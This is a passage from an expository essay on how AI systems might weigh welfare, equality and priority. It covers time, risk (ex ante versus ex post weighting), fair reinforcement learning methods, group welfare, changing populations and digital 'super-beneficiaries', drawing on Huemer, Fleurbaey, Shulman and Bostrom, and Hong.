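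Bou-Habib answers that it depends on how the earlier and later events are related. Nothing valuable connects Waterloo with a cookie, so their combination gives nobody a reason to eat the cookie. But suppose an opera singer has sung the first half of a lovely song and her partner has to decide whether to sing the rest. Completing the song gives him a reason to sing, in addition to the beauty of the second half, and he can act on that reason without changing the past. Moore had reasoned in the same way about punishment, arguing that once one evil exists, creating a second may be worthwhile because of the whole the two would form.

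This seems a good answer. The woman changes her mind because she judges the entire world when she chooses at the start, but only its second half when she chooses later. If she asked both times which world would be best overall, she would pick world 2 both times. Huemer concedes that the puzzles disappear for anyone who follows that rule. He still objects that two other rules are just as plausible, namely to choose the action with the best consequences and to choose the action that leads to the best future. Without additivity over time, the three rules can conflict.

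Bou-Habib claims that a holist can keep all three, and the song supports his claim about consequences. He is less convincing about the best future, because a future leaves out the past by definition, and the second half of world 4 is the better fifty years. A holist should probably give up the rule about the best future. Huemer defends that rule with a case where an action would make the rest of your life worse but your life as a whole better, and he thinks you shouldn't do it. But many people would tell someone to finish a book that has taken her thirty years, even if her last year would be more pleasant without it, though Huemer's view is tempting when the case is stated so abstractly.

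Huemer also argues that his premises deserve more trust than the belief in equality, because they are abstract and have no obvious connection with politics. That belief isn't universal. When he first presented the paper, he polled the philosophers present, and 13 thought equality was valuable in itself, 6 didn't, and 16 withheld judgement. But an abstract principle can still be false, and additivity over time seems less plausible when applied to songs, books or taking turns.

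Other critics have looked for a flaw in the reasoning itself. Carter (2006), in *A Defense of Egalitarianism*, says that the core argument rests on an equivocation. For example, "the value of the second half" can mean what those fifty years would be worth alone or what they add to the world they complete. In the first sense, the halves of worlds 2 and 3 are equally good, but a holist denies that their values add up to the value of the whole. In the second sense, the values do add up, but the second half of world 2 is worth more than the second half of world 3.

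Anyone who thinks equality between whole lives is valuable has to deny that value adds up over time. So does anyone who applies the priority view to whole lives, since they also rank world 2 above world 3. Egalitarians might not have noticed this commitment, but the argument doesn't refute their view.

Huemer (2012), in *Against Equality and Priority*, returned to the subject with an argument that doesn't mention time. It has roughly three premises. If one world is better than another for everyone who exists in either, it is better. If one world has a higher total, a higher average and no more inequality than another, it is better. And if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. For example, by the second premise, a world with one person at 8.99 is better than a world with two people at 4.49 each, because its total and average are higher and neither world has any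 inequality. Raising that person to 9 and adding someone at 0.01 is a further improvement by the first premise, if it is better for someone to exist at 0.01 than never to exist. By the third premise, 9 and 0.01 is then better than 4.49 each, even though the total is only 0.03 higher. An egalitarian can deny that a person can be better off for existing, or that adding someone at 0.01 next to someone at 9 is an improvement, but Bou-Habib's reply about time supports neither denial.

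### Giving up separate scores

A developer whose AI system affects many people will usually want to score each person separately and add up the scores. Someone who thinks that a distribution has value as a whole can't do this. Under the rule that deducts half the gap from the total, two people at 1 are worth 2 and two people at 9 are worth 18, so a person at 1 must score 1 and a person at 9 must score 9. One of each should then be worth 10, but the rule gives 6.

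The conditional reading and Broome's account both let the developer return to adding scores, but only if each person's score depends on everyone else's welfare. A system therefore couldn't work out the value of a benefit to Ana from her records alone. The priority view avoids this problem because it considers only Ana's own level of welfare. But if that level means her welfare over her whole life, the developer still can't score each period separately.

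Scoring each period separately can also defeat the purpose of caring about equality. Suppose an AI system has to choose at half-time between the second halves of worlds 2 and 4, and the developer has told it to subtract half the gap between Antoinette's and Bubba's benefits from their total in each period. World 2 would give Antoinette 50 and Bubba 100, for a score of 150 − 25 = 125. World 4 would give them 100 and 60, for a score of 160 − 20 = 140. The system chooses world 4, by a wider margin than if it had ignored inequality. If the same rule is applied to their averages over whole lives, world 2 scores 150 and world 4 scores 132.5. This is a problem for training methods that add up a reward at each step, because the system would need a record of how Antoinette and Bubba had fared in the first fifty years to choose world 2.

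## Weighting when outcomes are uncertain or spread over time

An AI system can seldom be sure what its actions will lead to, so it usually chooses the action with the best expected result. Suppose it has one good to give to either Ana or Ben. Whoever gets it will have a welfare of 16, and the other will stay at 0. The system can give the good to Ana outright or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. Expected total welfare is 16 in both cases, so a system that maximises the total has no reason to toss the coin.

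In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) used a case like this against Harsanyi. He thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a "fair shake". In *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2018) mention a version by the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother with one present and two children would rather draw lots than give it directly to either child.

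Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't by itself explain her preference. If we add the square roots of the benefits, giving the good to Ana scores √16 + √0 = 4. The toss also scores 4, whichever way the coin falls. The toss scores higher only if we apply the weights before the coin falls, to what each person can expect.

### Before or after the coin falls

*Ex post* weighting scores each possible outcome and then takes the expected value of the scores. *Ex ante* weighting calculates each person's expected welfare and then applies the weights. The order makes no difference on the sum view, but it does with a curve such as the square root. Suppose the system has a third option, which gives Ana and Ben 7 units each with certainty.

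| | Expected total | Ex post score | Ex ante score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to Ana for certain | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss for the 16 | 16 | 4 | 5.66 |
| 7 each for certain | 14 | 5.29 | 5.29 |

Ex post weighting ranks a guaranteed 7 units each above the toss. Ex ante weighting ranks the toss higher because each person expects 8 units from it, and 2 × √8 (about 5.66) is greater than 2 × √7 (about 5.29).

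The conflict can arise even when both options are uncertain. Mongin and Pivato compare two coin tosses. The first leaves the winner at 81 and the loser at 9, and the second leaves them at 64 and 25. Each person expects 45 from the first toss and 44.5 from the second, so ex ante weighting favours the first. The square roots of the two people's final levels add up to 12 after the first toss and 13 after the second, so ex post weighting favours the second.

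### What ex ante weighting gives up

A system that tosses the coin for the 16 units is certain to end up with an outcome that it ranks below 7 each. It therefore violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that one option is better than another if its outcome is better however events unfold.

*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) gives a larger example, in which climate change will either help people at extreme latitudes and harm those nearer the equator, or do the reverse. Both results are much worse than no climate change because they are so unequal. But if nobody's expected welfare falls, ex ante weighting treats the change as harmless. Fleurbaey defends dominance by imagining an adviser who shares our values and knows what will happen. In the coin case, the adviser would recommend the 7s whichever way the coin was going to fall, so we can follow that advice without knowing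 the outcome.

Ex ante weighting also gives the system a reason to abandon its plan after the toss. If Ana wins and the system can still switch to 7 each, a fresh calculation gives 4 for leaving things alone and 5.29 for switching, so the system would undo the result of a toss it had just judged best. If it could toss again instead, it would, because a new toss restores an expected 8 units each, and after that toss it would have the same reason for another. This violates *dynamic consistency*, which requires an agent to keep to its plan unless it learns something it hadn't allowed for.

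The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal reply that the system should calculate expected welfare once, at the relevant time, and let later decisions depend on what has already happened. Ben has had his chance, so nobody owes him another. This seems right, and Machina's mother would presumably tell the losing child the same. But the system then has to keep a record of the toss, because people's current positions don't show whether Ben lost a fair draw or was never in one.

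### Harsanyi's and Broome's replies to Diamond

Harsanyi answered Diamond in 1975 by insisting that someone who judges for society must meet ordinary standards of rationality, which to him meant expected utility theory. Sen pointed out that this assumes what is in dispute, because the coin case is a test of those standards. Harsanyi also argued that a "great lottery of life" has already determined who would be Ana and who would be Ben, so giving the good to Ana is itself the result of a lottery. Mongin and Pivato cite work by Grant and colleagues that treats a chance of being someone else differently from a chance of getting something oneself. Another problem with the lottery argument is that it would justify a system that gave every such good to Ana.

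Broome's reply is more promising. If it matters to Ben that he had a fair chance, the table omits part of his welfare, and he is better off after losing a toss than after being passed over. Suppose the chance is worth one unit to whoever loses. The toss then scores √16 + √1 = 5 ex post, so it ranks above giving the good to Ana, and this ranking does not violate dominance. The toss still scores less than the sure 7s, which it would match only if the chance were worth about 1.67 units. A developer would need some way to estimate how much the chance is worth. Fleurbaey accepts that having had a chance can be a fact about one person's life, but he wants any aversion to inequality to appear in the formula, where people can see how strong it is.

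### What ex post weighting gives up

Ana and Ben each expect 8 units from the toss and 7 from the alternative. A system that chooses the alternative overrules both of them, so it violates the unanimity premise in Harsanyi's theorem.

Fleurbaey thinks the two people's agreement matters less than it appears to, because if they knew the result, the winner would favour the toss and the loser would favour the 7s. When the system chooses, the only uncertainty about the toss is which of them will end up at 16 and which at 0, and an impartial judge should ignore that.

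Adler and Chris Sanchirico (2006) also favor ex post weighting. Mongin and Pivato quote their advice to focus on "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". Ex post weighting usually justifies spending more on protection against pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters. Everyone faces a small risk from these events, but they harm a few people severely, so expected welfare can be fairly equal even though the outcome will not be.

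Overruling people is harder to defend when a gamble creates no inequality. Suppose one toss decides for both Ana and Ben, so that they either both get 16 or both get 0. Ex post, this scores half of 8, or 4, and the system again chooses the 7s. Yet both expect more from the toss, and they would be equal whatever happened. The same problem arises if Ana is the only person involved. Her toss scores 2 and a sure 7 scores 2.65, so under the priority view the system must refuse a gamble that is better for her in expectation, even though it affects no one else.

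### Fleurbaey's compromise

Fleurbaey avoids this result by first finding, for each possible outcome, the equal level of welfare that would be just as good, as in the Atkinson index, and then taking the expected value of those levels. With square roots, an outcome in which two people have 16 and 0 is as good as one in which each has 4, because the average square root is 2 in both.

The toss between Ana and Ben is therefore worth 4, so the system chooses the sure 7s. The toss that decides for both is worth either 16 or 0, an average of 8, so the system accepts it. Fleurbaey proves that any rule must essentially take this form if it satisfies dominance and respects unanimity both when there is no risk and when everyone is equal whatever happens. The sum view also takes this form, with the average as its equivalent level. Fleurbaey suspects that people who want extra caution when a whole population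 shares one risk are worrying about later generations, who should already be in the calculation.

His rule gives up separability. Suppose a system must choose between a sure 7 for Ana and a coin toss that gives her 16 or 0, while Ben's welfare stays the same either way. If the rule uses square roots, the system should choose the toss when Ben's welfare is below about 0.6 and the sure 7 when it is above that. Fleurbaey observes that in real life only the dead face no risk. The rule could therefore make a decision about the future depend on how well off people were centuries ago. Parfit made the same objection to average welfare. Leaving out the dead doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking could then change as people die.

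Two gambles show that this is more than a fault in one formula. In the first, Ana gets 4.01 on heads and 0.01 on tails, while Ben gets 2 either way. In the second, Ana and Ben each get 2.99 on heads and 0.99 on tails.

Compared with 2 units each for certain, the first gamble is slightly better for Ana and equally good for Ben, while the second is slightly worse for both. If we respect people's expectations even in these simple cases, the first gamble must be better than the second. But on heads the second gamble gives each person 2.99, while the first gives Ana 4.01 and Ben 2. On tails the second gives each person 0.99, while the first gives Ana 0.01 and Ben 2. Anyone who cares even moderately about distribution will prefer the second gamble's result in both cases, and so by dominance must prefer the second gamble. Fleurbaey proves that only a sum of welfare, perhaps with fixed weights for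 particular people, avoids contradictions of this kind.

*Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) examines which versions of his rule ignore the welfare of the dead. The only candidates are the sum and a special multiplicative formula. The multiplicative formula allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if people's possible welfare levels stay within certain limits.

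Other compromises mix the two orders, for example by averaging the ex ante and ex post scores. The average is 5.29 for the sure 7s, 4.83 for the toss between Ana and Ben, and 4 for giving the good to Ana. Many people would probably rank the options that way. Fleurbaey objects that such mixtures combine the drawbacks of both orders, and this one does. It ranks the 7s above a toss that both people prefer, and it ranks the toss above giving the good to Ana, even though the two lead to equally good outcomes.

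*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) describes a more practical approach from research on dividing goods. The approach combines exact guarantees about what people can expect with looser guarantees about every possible result. For instance, a system might share most items evenly and toss a coin only for the last one.

### Repeated tosses

The conflict largely disappears when the same two people face many tosses. Suppose the system must commit in advance to independent tosses or to the same number of rounds with 7 units each, and we take the square root of each person's final total. With three rounds, the 7s still score higher ex post, at 9.17 to 8.97. With four, the tosses score higher, at 10.71 to 10.58, because the luck has started to even out.

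*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) gives similar advice for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It recommends ex post weighting when a single run matters, and ex ante weighting when the system runs many times and the rewards accumulate. But the rewards have to accumulate for the same people. If a system serves a million users once each, those who get a bad outcome have no later run to make up for it.

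The result also depends on applying the square root to final totals. If we score each round separately, every toss gets 4 and every pair of 7s gets 5.29, however many rounds there are.

### Whole lives or moments

Suppose Ana has had a much better life than Ben, but today she is in agony and he is only uncomfortable. There is one dose of painkiller, which would do either of them the same amount of good. Ben gets it if priority goes to the person with the worse life, but Ana gets it if priority goes to the person who is worse off now. Many people would give it to Ana, which suggests that how badly off someone is at a given moment matters, at least when the suffering is severe.

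Scoring each moment separately works badly for benefits that people can take in turns. Suppose an AI system hands out ten units, one at each step, to two people who start with nothing, and the score for each step is the sum of the square roots of what each person receives in that step. One person gets 1 and the other gets 0, so every step scores 1. After ten steps the total score is 10, whether the two took turns or one of them got everything.

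| | Each step scored separately | Final totals scored once | Running totals scored at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 10 | 4.47 | 31.3 |
| Five to Ana, then five to Ben | 10 | 4.47 | 27.9 |
| All ten to Ana | 10 | 3.16 | 22.5 |

Weighting the final totals gives the sequence with favouritism a lower score (√10 ≈ 3.16) than an equal split (2 × √5 ≈ 4.47). It doesn't account for Ben's five-step wait in the second sequence, but scoring the running totals at every step does.

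*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) calls the last two methods long-term and anytime fairness. It opens with two plans for shipping 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. In the first, country A gets its 40,000 in the first two months and country B gets its 40,000 in the last two. In the second, both get 10,000 every month. The totals are equal, but the second plan seems fairer. However, early doses prevent more illness, so equal numbers of vaccines may not bring equal benefits, and a whole-life measure of welfare would already reflect the difference. The example therefore doesn't quite show that fairness at each moment matters in itself. Checking the running totals every month is still useful if the developer can count vaccines but can't measure welfare.

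Their framework also allows checks at chosen points, such as after every million doses. They point out that if each check is reduced to a single score before the scores are combined, the scores don't show who was ahead. This is a problem if A is ahead in one month and B in the next, because we might want the two leads to cancel out.

### Why the system needs a record

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision. Weighting each person's total breaks that assumption. If Ana has five units and Ben has none, another unit adds 1 to the score if it goes to Ben and only 0.21 if it goes to Ana. If Ben has the five units instead, the figures are reversed. The system can't determine which choice is better without a record of what each person has already received. Huemer's premise about adding value over time therefore matters in engineering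 too, because the value of the remaining steps depends on the steps already taken.

A system without a record could toss a coin at each of the ten steps and do almost as well as taking turns, with an expected score of 4.41 against 4.47. The loss can be much larger in other cases. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one of n users, chosen at random, first receives one unit. The system must then choose one user to leave out and give one unit to everyone else. With a record, it leaves out the user who already has a unit, and everyone ends up with 1. Without a record, it has to guess, and a wrong guess leaves somebody at 0, which makes Nash welfare 0. Its expected Nash welfare is therefore 1/n, or a tenth with ten users.

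Once the running totals are part of the state, a developer can go back to ordinary rewards by making the reward at each step the increase in the weighted score. A person's first unit earns 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32, and over ten steps of taking turns these rewards add up to the final weighted score of 4.47. This works only for ex post weighting. Under ex ante weighting, the value of a unit to Ana depends on how much she receives on average over all the ways events could have gone, and a record of what actually happened doesn't contain that average.

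### Methods for fair reinforcement learning

Developers could try to avoid all this by giving each person a fixed weight. Fan and colleagues describe a delivery company whose system neglects some areas. Its engineers raise the reward for deliveries there, and the system starts neglecting other areas instead. A fixed weight doesn't fall as a person receives more, so the objective gives the system no incentive to move on to the next person.

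Their own method, Welfare Q-Learning, estimates how much each person will receive in future from each available action. It adds these estimates to what people have received so far and picks the action with the best weighted result. They tested it on a simulated taxi with several routes, each representing a different user. Fixed weights produced the highest total but the lowest Nash welfare of the methods compared, because the taxi favoured the shortest routes. Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total. It did worse when it left out what users had already received, and it learned more slowly as the number of users grew.

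Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, reduces the amount of experience a system needs. After each real step, it computes what would have happened if the records had been different. In a simulated doughnut shop, the system can therefore learn about serving a customer who has already had three doughnuts by serving one who has had none. In simulations with five customers, FairQCM reached higher Nash welfare than the other learning methods they tried. Both sets of experiments used small artificial worlds, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would perform with many real users.

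Ex post weighting is also harder to compute. Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The problem includes dividing up indivisible items one at a time, which is already known to be this hard. They note that an efficient method can find the best policy for ex ante Nash welfare.

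Several recent papers use the ex ante order. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies maximin, a Gini formula and Nash welfare to each agent's expected reward. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does the same with the ε family, which ranges from the sum to maximin. *FairDICE* (2025) also uses that family but learns from existing data, which helps when experimenting on people would be risky.

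*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Fan and colleagues for maximising the expected value of a weighted score. It argues that this can't guarantee fair treatment because the score isn't linear in people's rewards. Fan and colleagues chose to score each run before averaging, to avoid calling a system fair when it is unfair in every run. The nonlinearity explains why averaging before scoring can give a different result, but it doesn't settle which order is fair. That depends on whether a fair chance is enough, which Diamond and Adler disagree about.

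If a system runs indefinitely, the total benefits it has to record may grow without limit. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can't keep track of such totals, although in practice a system may stop before this matters. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older benefits less weight, which keeps the totals bounded. For example, if the record fades by 10% at every step, someone who receives one unit per step never has more than ten on record. This is a compromise between comparing people's benefits over whole lives and comparing them at single moments, and it favours anyone whose advantages came early. After 22 steps, about nine tenths of an advantage is gone from the record, even if the person who missed out never caught up.

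## Groups and populations as beneficiaries

So far, every score has belonged to one person, and the same people have existed whichever plan the AI system chose. But developers often want a system to benefit a group, such as a hospital's patients, a country or humanity as a whole. Groups gain and lose members, sometimes because of what the AI system does. And if some future AI systems have welfare of their own, their makers could add beneficiaries just by copying software.

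### Three ways to benefit a group

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system that benefits its nurses. The managers might want every nurse to gain, or they might want the nurses' total or average welfare to rise. A new rota that helps ninety nurses a lot and leaves ten slightly worse off would raise total and average welfare, but it wouldn't benefit every nurse. The managers might instead want the system to serve the nurses' union, which has its own aims. The union's main aim might be to recruit members before the next pay talks, even if this does little for the nurses who already belong to it.

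Neither total nor average well-being is a very good measure of how well a group is doing. Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, discusses two examples from the philosopher Ben Bradley. If we go by the total, a billion people with superb lives are worse off as a group than a large enough number of people whose lives are barely good. If we go by the average, a group of 99 unhappy people and one extraordinarily well-off person, George, can be better off than 100 people who are all doing moderately well. (If the 100 are each at 10 and the 99 are each at −1, George has to be above 1,099.) Bradley still considers the average the most plausible option.

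On both measures, a group's welfare depends only on the welfare of its members. Wiland thinks this may be wrong for a company, whose welfare might consist of its profits, market share or success in its mission. A crowd waiting for a shop to open, by contrast, may have no welfare as a group.

In *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, Takahashi (2026) describes a company that raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. Every employee and shareholder gains, but the company loses money, and it seems natural to call the decision bad for the company. An AI system that served the company would advise against the increases, while one that served its members might recommend them.

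Takahashi argues that organised groups such as firms and states can have welfare. They set goals and plans through their own decision procedures, and on many theories of welfare a being does better when it gets what it wants. The usual objection is that only conscious beings have welfare, and companies aren't conscious. Takahashi suggests requiring only that a thing either be capable of consciousness or have a part that has welfare. This rules out chairs but not companies, whose employees have welfare.

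This answers the objection but leaves open how much weight a developer should give a company's welfare, and Takahashi is inclined to give groups only partial moral status. Scoring groups separately also risks counting the same benefit twice. Wiland suggests that you may be better off simply because your department is thriving. If so, the department's success is already part of your welfare, and an objective that adds a separate score for the department counts it again.

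### Weighting people or weighting groups

Even if a group's welfare is just the total of its members' welfare, we still have to choose whether to give extra weight to worse-off people or to worse-off groups. Suppose one group has two people with welfare levels of 1 and 15, another has two people at 7 each, and an AI system can give one more unit of welfare to one person. If the system maximizes the sum of the square roots of each person's welfare, it will give the unit to the person at 1, who is in the first group. If it instead maximizes the sum of the square roots of each group's total, it will give the unit to someone in the second group, because that group's total is 14 and the first group's is 16.

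| Who gets the unit | Rise in score, weighting people | Rise in score, weighting groups |
|---|---|---|
| The person at 1 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| The person at 15 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Either person at 7 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

For example, an AI system might have one unit of welfare to give to someone in either of two groups, the first with people at 1 and 15 and the second with two people at 7. If the system gives priority to worse-off people, it helps the person at 1. If it gives priority to worse-off groups, it helps someone at 7, because the second group's total is 14 and the first group's is 16. Weighting only groups also makes helping the person at 1 count the same as helping the person at 15. A developer can weight both people and groups by adding up the square roots of people's welfare within each group, then taking the square root of each group's result. In this example, the unit then goes to the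 person at 1.

Unequal group sizes complicate this further. Suppose ten people are at 3 and two people are at 7. If we score each group by the square root of its total, the unit goes to one of the two people at 7, because their group's total is 14 and the larger group's is 30. Using averages instead of totals gives the same result. The larger group's average is lower, but a unit raises it by only a tenth, compared with a half for the smaller group. The unit goes to someone at 3 only if we also multiply each group's score by the number of people in it. Someone who designs a training method to protect the worst-off group has to make the same choices.

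### When the number of people can change

The priority view's formula comes from a theorem about outcomes in which the same people exist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats changing populations as a separate problem. One question is whether to add up everyone's score or take the average. The two methods rank outcomes in the same order when the number of people is fixed.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are at their baseline levels of 1, 4 and 9, and an AI system's action would lead to the birth of a fourth person, Dan, without affecting the others.

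| | Without Dan | Dan at 2 | Dan at 4.4 | Dan at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 14 | 16 | 18.4 | 20 |
| Average welfare | 4.67 | 4 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Total of square roots | 6 | 7.41 | 8.10 | 8.45 |
| Average of square roots | 2 | 1.85 | 2.02 | 2.11 |

Adding Dan raises both totals whenever his welfare is above zero. It raises average welfare only if his welfare is above the existing average of 4.67. It raises the priority view's average, which is the average of the square roots, if his welfare is above 4, because on that view the actual distribution is as good as one in which everyone has 4. So if Dan's welfare is 4.4, adding him lowers average welfare but raises the priority view's average.

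Judging populations by their average welfare implies that adding someone who has a good life and harms nobody can be bad, and that adding someone who has a bad life can be good. If everyone had a welfare of −10, for example, a new person at −5 would raise the average. Parfit also objected that whether to have a child now would depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

Ranking populations by total welfare has a different problem, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any population of people with wonderful lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living has a higher total. The priority view is meant to help the worst off, but it makes this problem worse if we add up people's scores. If each person's score is the square root of their welfare, one person at 100 scores 10, while eleven people at 1 score 11 together. The view therefore ranks the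 eleven badly off people above the one, even though their total welfare is only 11 instead of 100.

*The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* asks why holders of the priority view must add up scores rather than average them. One possible answer is that the priority view is about benefiting people, and people with good lives benefit from coming into existence. That answer depends on whether existing can make anyone better off, which was also in dispute in Huemer's second argument against equality. Brown (2007), in *Prioritarianism for variable populations*, concludes that the simplest version of the priority view is untenable when the number of people can change, and proposes revised versions.

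When the population is fixed, adding a constant to everyone's score does not change any ranking. When its size varies, the constant can change rankings, because each new person adds it to the total again. At ε = 2, for example, a person's score is −1/x, so a new person with welfare 100 lowers the total by 0.01, and adding anyone at all would be bad. If the score is 1 − 1/x instead, adding a person is good when their welfare is above 1 and bad when it is below. The welfare level at which an extra person makes no difference to the total is the critical level, and the developer has to choose it.

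In *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) class the total, priority and critical-level views as additive because they treat the value of a world as a sum of separate contributions. Average views are not additive, but in a large population the practical difference can be small. If ten billion people have an average welfare of 50, adding a few thousand more hardly changes that average, so the average view ranks options almost exactly as a critical-level view with the level set at 50 would.

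### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. On the sum view, the rest of us should give these monsters everything we have, which Nozick saw as a problem for utilitarianism. Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times as good as the best human life, but he noted that a large enough population could have the same effect.

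In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that AI developers might eventually create digital minds that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin define a digital mind as a conscious individual whose mental states come from an inorganic computer instead of a brain. Shulman and Bostrom call such an efficient being a "super-beneficiary", a term they consider less insulting than "utility monster". They distinguish it from a "super-patient", whose interests would count for more because of its higher moral status, however strong those interests were.

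"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways in which digital minds could get more welfare than humans from the same resources. One is that software is quick to copy. Another is that digital minds could use less energy. The energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year. A third is speed, since computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

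Other ways to create minds with more welfare than ours depend on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, designers could remove the boredom that limits ours, or create pleasures more intense than any human has felt. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that evolution gave us stronger pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much. If welfare is getting what one wants, designers could make a mind with unusually strong preferences, or one whose only preference is already satisfied, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. If it consists of goods such as friendship and knowledge, digital minds might have more of those too. Minds could also be much larger or smaller than ours, and it would be a coincidence if human size were the most efficient for producing welfare.

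*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post written for Arb Research, disputes several of these routes. Digital minds may have most of the world's welfare if they are numerous, but this doesn't make any individual mind efficient. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever, which would be a poor life if a good life needs a balance of different goods. The post also questions whether one mind's most intense pleasure can exceed another's, which is a version of the old problem of comparing people's welfare. These objections weaken particular routes, but Shulman and Bostrom need only one route to work. A more basic uncertainty is whether AI systems can have welfare at all.

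If super-beneficiaries existed, the sum view would require giving them all resources and letting humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Measured by total welfare, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that for humans it might be at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because an economy of digital minds would be astronomically rich.

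The 90% is a guess. It presumably assumes that extra resources do little for people who are already rich. But as the same forum post points out, Bostrom had earlier suggested that advanced technology might make human lives much better in new ways that take a lot of resources. If he was right, a 0.01% share could leave humans far worse off than they might have been.

### Beneficent Replacement

Giving priority to the worse off protects humans from super-beneficiaries to some extent when there is only one of each, because each further unit of benefit to the better-off being counts for less. *Group prioritarianism* (Hong 2024) shows that this protection disappears when an AI developer can create more super-beneficiaries.

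Hong assumes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, or "supers", each with a hundred times the human's welfare. He then defines *Beneficent Replacement* as the principle that replacing one happy human with ten such supers always makes a population better. A population of 100 happy humans could be replaced this way, one person at a time. If each step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final population, with 1,000 supers and no humans, is the best in the sequence.

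Each step is acceptable on nearly every view discussed so far. If the human's welfare is 1, each of the ten supers has a welfare of 100, so each replacement raises total welfare by 999. Average welfare also rises, from 1 at the start to 100 at the end. On the priority view with square roots, the human contributes 1 to the total and the ten supers contribute 10 each. Even a rule that ignores all welfare above the human maximum ranks ten beings at that maximum above one. The replacements are also acceptable on a critical-level view, unless the critical level is so high that supers themselves would hardly be worth creating.

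The Gini formula from the equality view doesn't prevent the replacement of humans with supers either. It deducts from the score for the gap between the two groups while both exist, but total welfare rises so fast that each replacement still raises the score. Replacing the last human even adds a little extra to the score, because it also removes the inequality.

One way to resist is to say that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. The supers don't exist before the replacement, so on this strong *person-affecting* view they can't be better off for it. But this view is close to the Slogan that Temkin rejected, and it has the same problem when a generation uses up natural resources under a policy that also changes which children are born. Nobody is worse off under that policy, so on the strong view it can't be worse than conserving the resources.

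The strong view also makes many outcomes impossible to rank. Hong imagines a world in which a super named Super Siri has replaced a human, and supposes that this world is exactly as good as the original. If we make Super Siri a hundred times happier without harming anyone, the result must be better than the original world. But on the strong view it can't be better, because nobody is better off than in the original world, where Super Siri didn't exist. So the first two worlds can't have been equally good, and on this view they must be *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. A weaker version counts benefits to particular people as one of several considerations, but then higher total welfare can still make replacement better overall.

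Utilitarians may accept the conclusion. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a consistent utilitarian has no inherent preference for a future of humans over a future of sentient AI systems, although human extinction would still be terrible for the people alive at the time. This objection is weaker if supers replace humans gradually over generations and nobody dies early. Hong instead starts from the judgement that sacrificing all of humanity would be wrong, and looks for a theory that explains why in terms of welfare alone.

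### Hong's group prioritarianism

Hong's theory gives priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. He motivates it with three cases. In the first, two equally well-off people are equally qualified for a job that would benefit them equally, but only one belongs to a historically marginalised group. In the second, a once-oppressed group now has the same welfare as its former oppressors, and we could transfer some welfare to it. In the third, we can build either a nature reserve, where the last 100 polar bears would have 5 units of welfare each per year, or a mall, which would give 1,000 people 1 extra unit each. The mall would add 1,000 units and the reserve only 500, but Hong expects many people to choose the reserve.

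These intuitions might have other sources. *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* distinguishes helping a species survive from promoting the total welfare of its members. Someone who cares about the survival of polar bears needn't think that a unit of welfare counts for more because a polar bear has it. Likewise, a debt to people whose ancestors suffered an injustice could be a matter of rights. Hong acknowledges such explanations but wants to see how much a theory based only on welfare can explain.

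For humans and supers, the formula is

value of an outcome = g(total welfare of supers) + g(total welfare of humans)

where g is a concave curve, as on the priority view. Because ten supers with a hundred times the welfare cost as much as one human, supers as a group are 1,000 times as efficient as humans. If humans get x% of all resources and supers get y%, the human total is x and the supers' total is 1,000y, with x + y = 100.

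With square roots, we have to maximise √(1,000y) + √x. At the best division, moving a little from one group to the other makes no difference, so the two slopes must be equal:

√1,000 / (2√y) = 1 / (2√x)

This gives y = 1,000x, so humans get about 0.1% of the resources. With logarithms, the factor of 1,000 only adds a constant, so the best division is half each. If supers were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get 0.01% with square roots. Hong finds this striking because it matches the compromise Shulman and Bostrom suggested. But their figure was an illustrative guess, so the match isn't evidence for square roots.

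We can do the same calculation for any curve in the ε family. If supers are k times as efficient, one more unit of resources adds k · (ky)^(−ε) to the score when supers get it and x^(−ε) when humans do. Setting these equal and rearranging gives

y / x = k^((1−ε)/ε)

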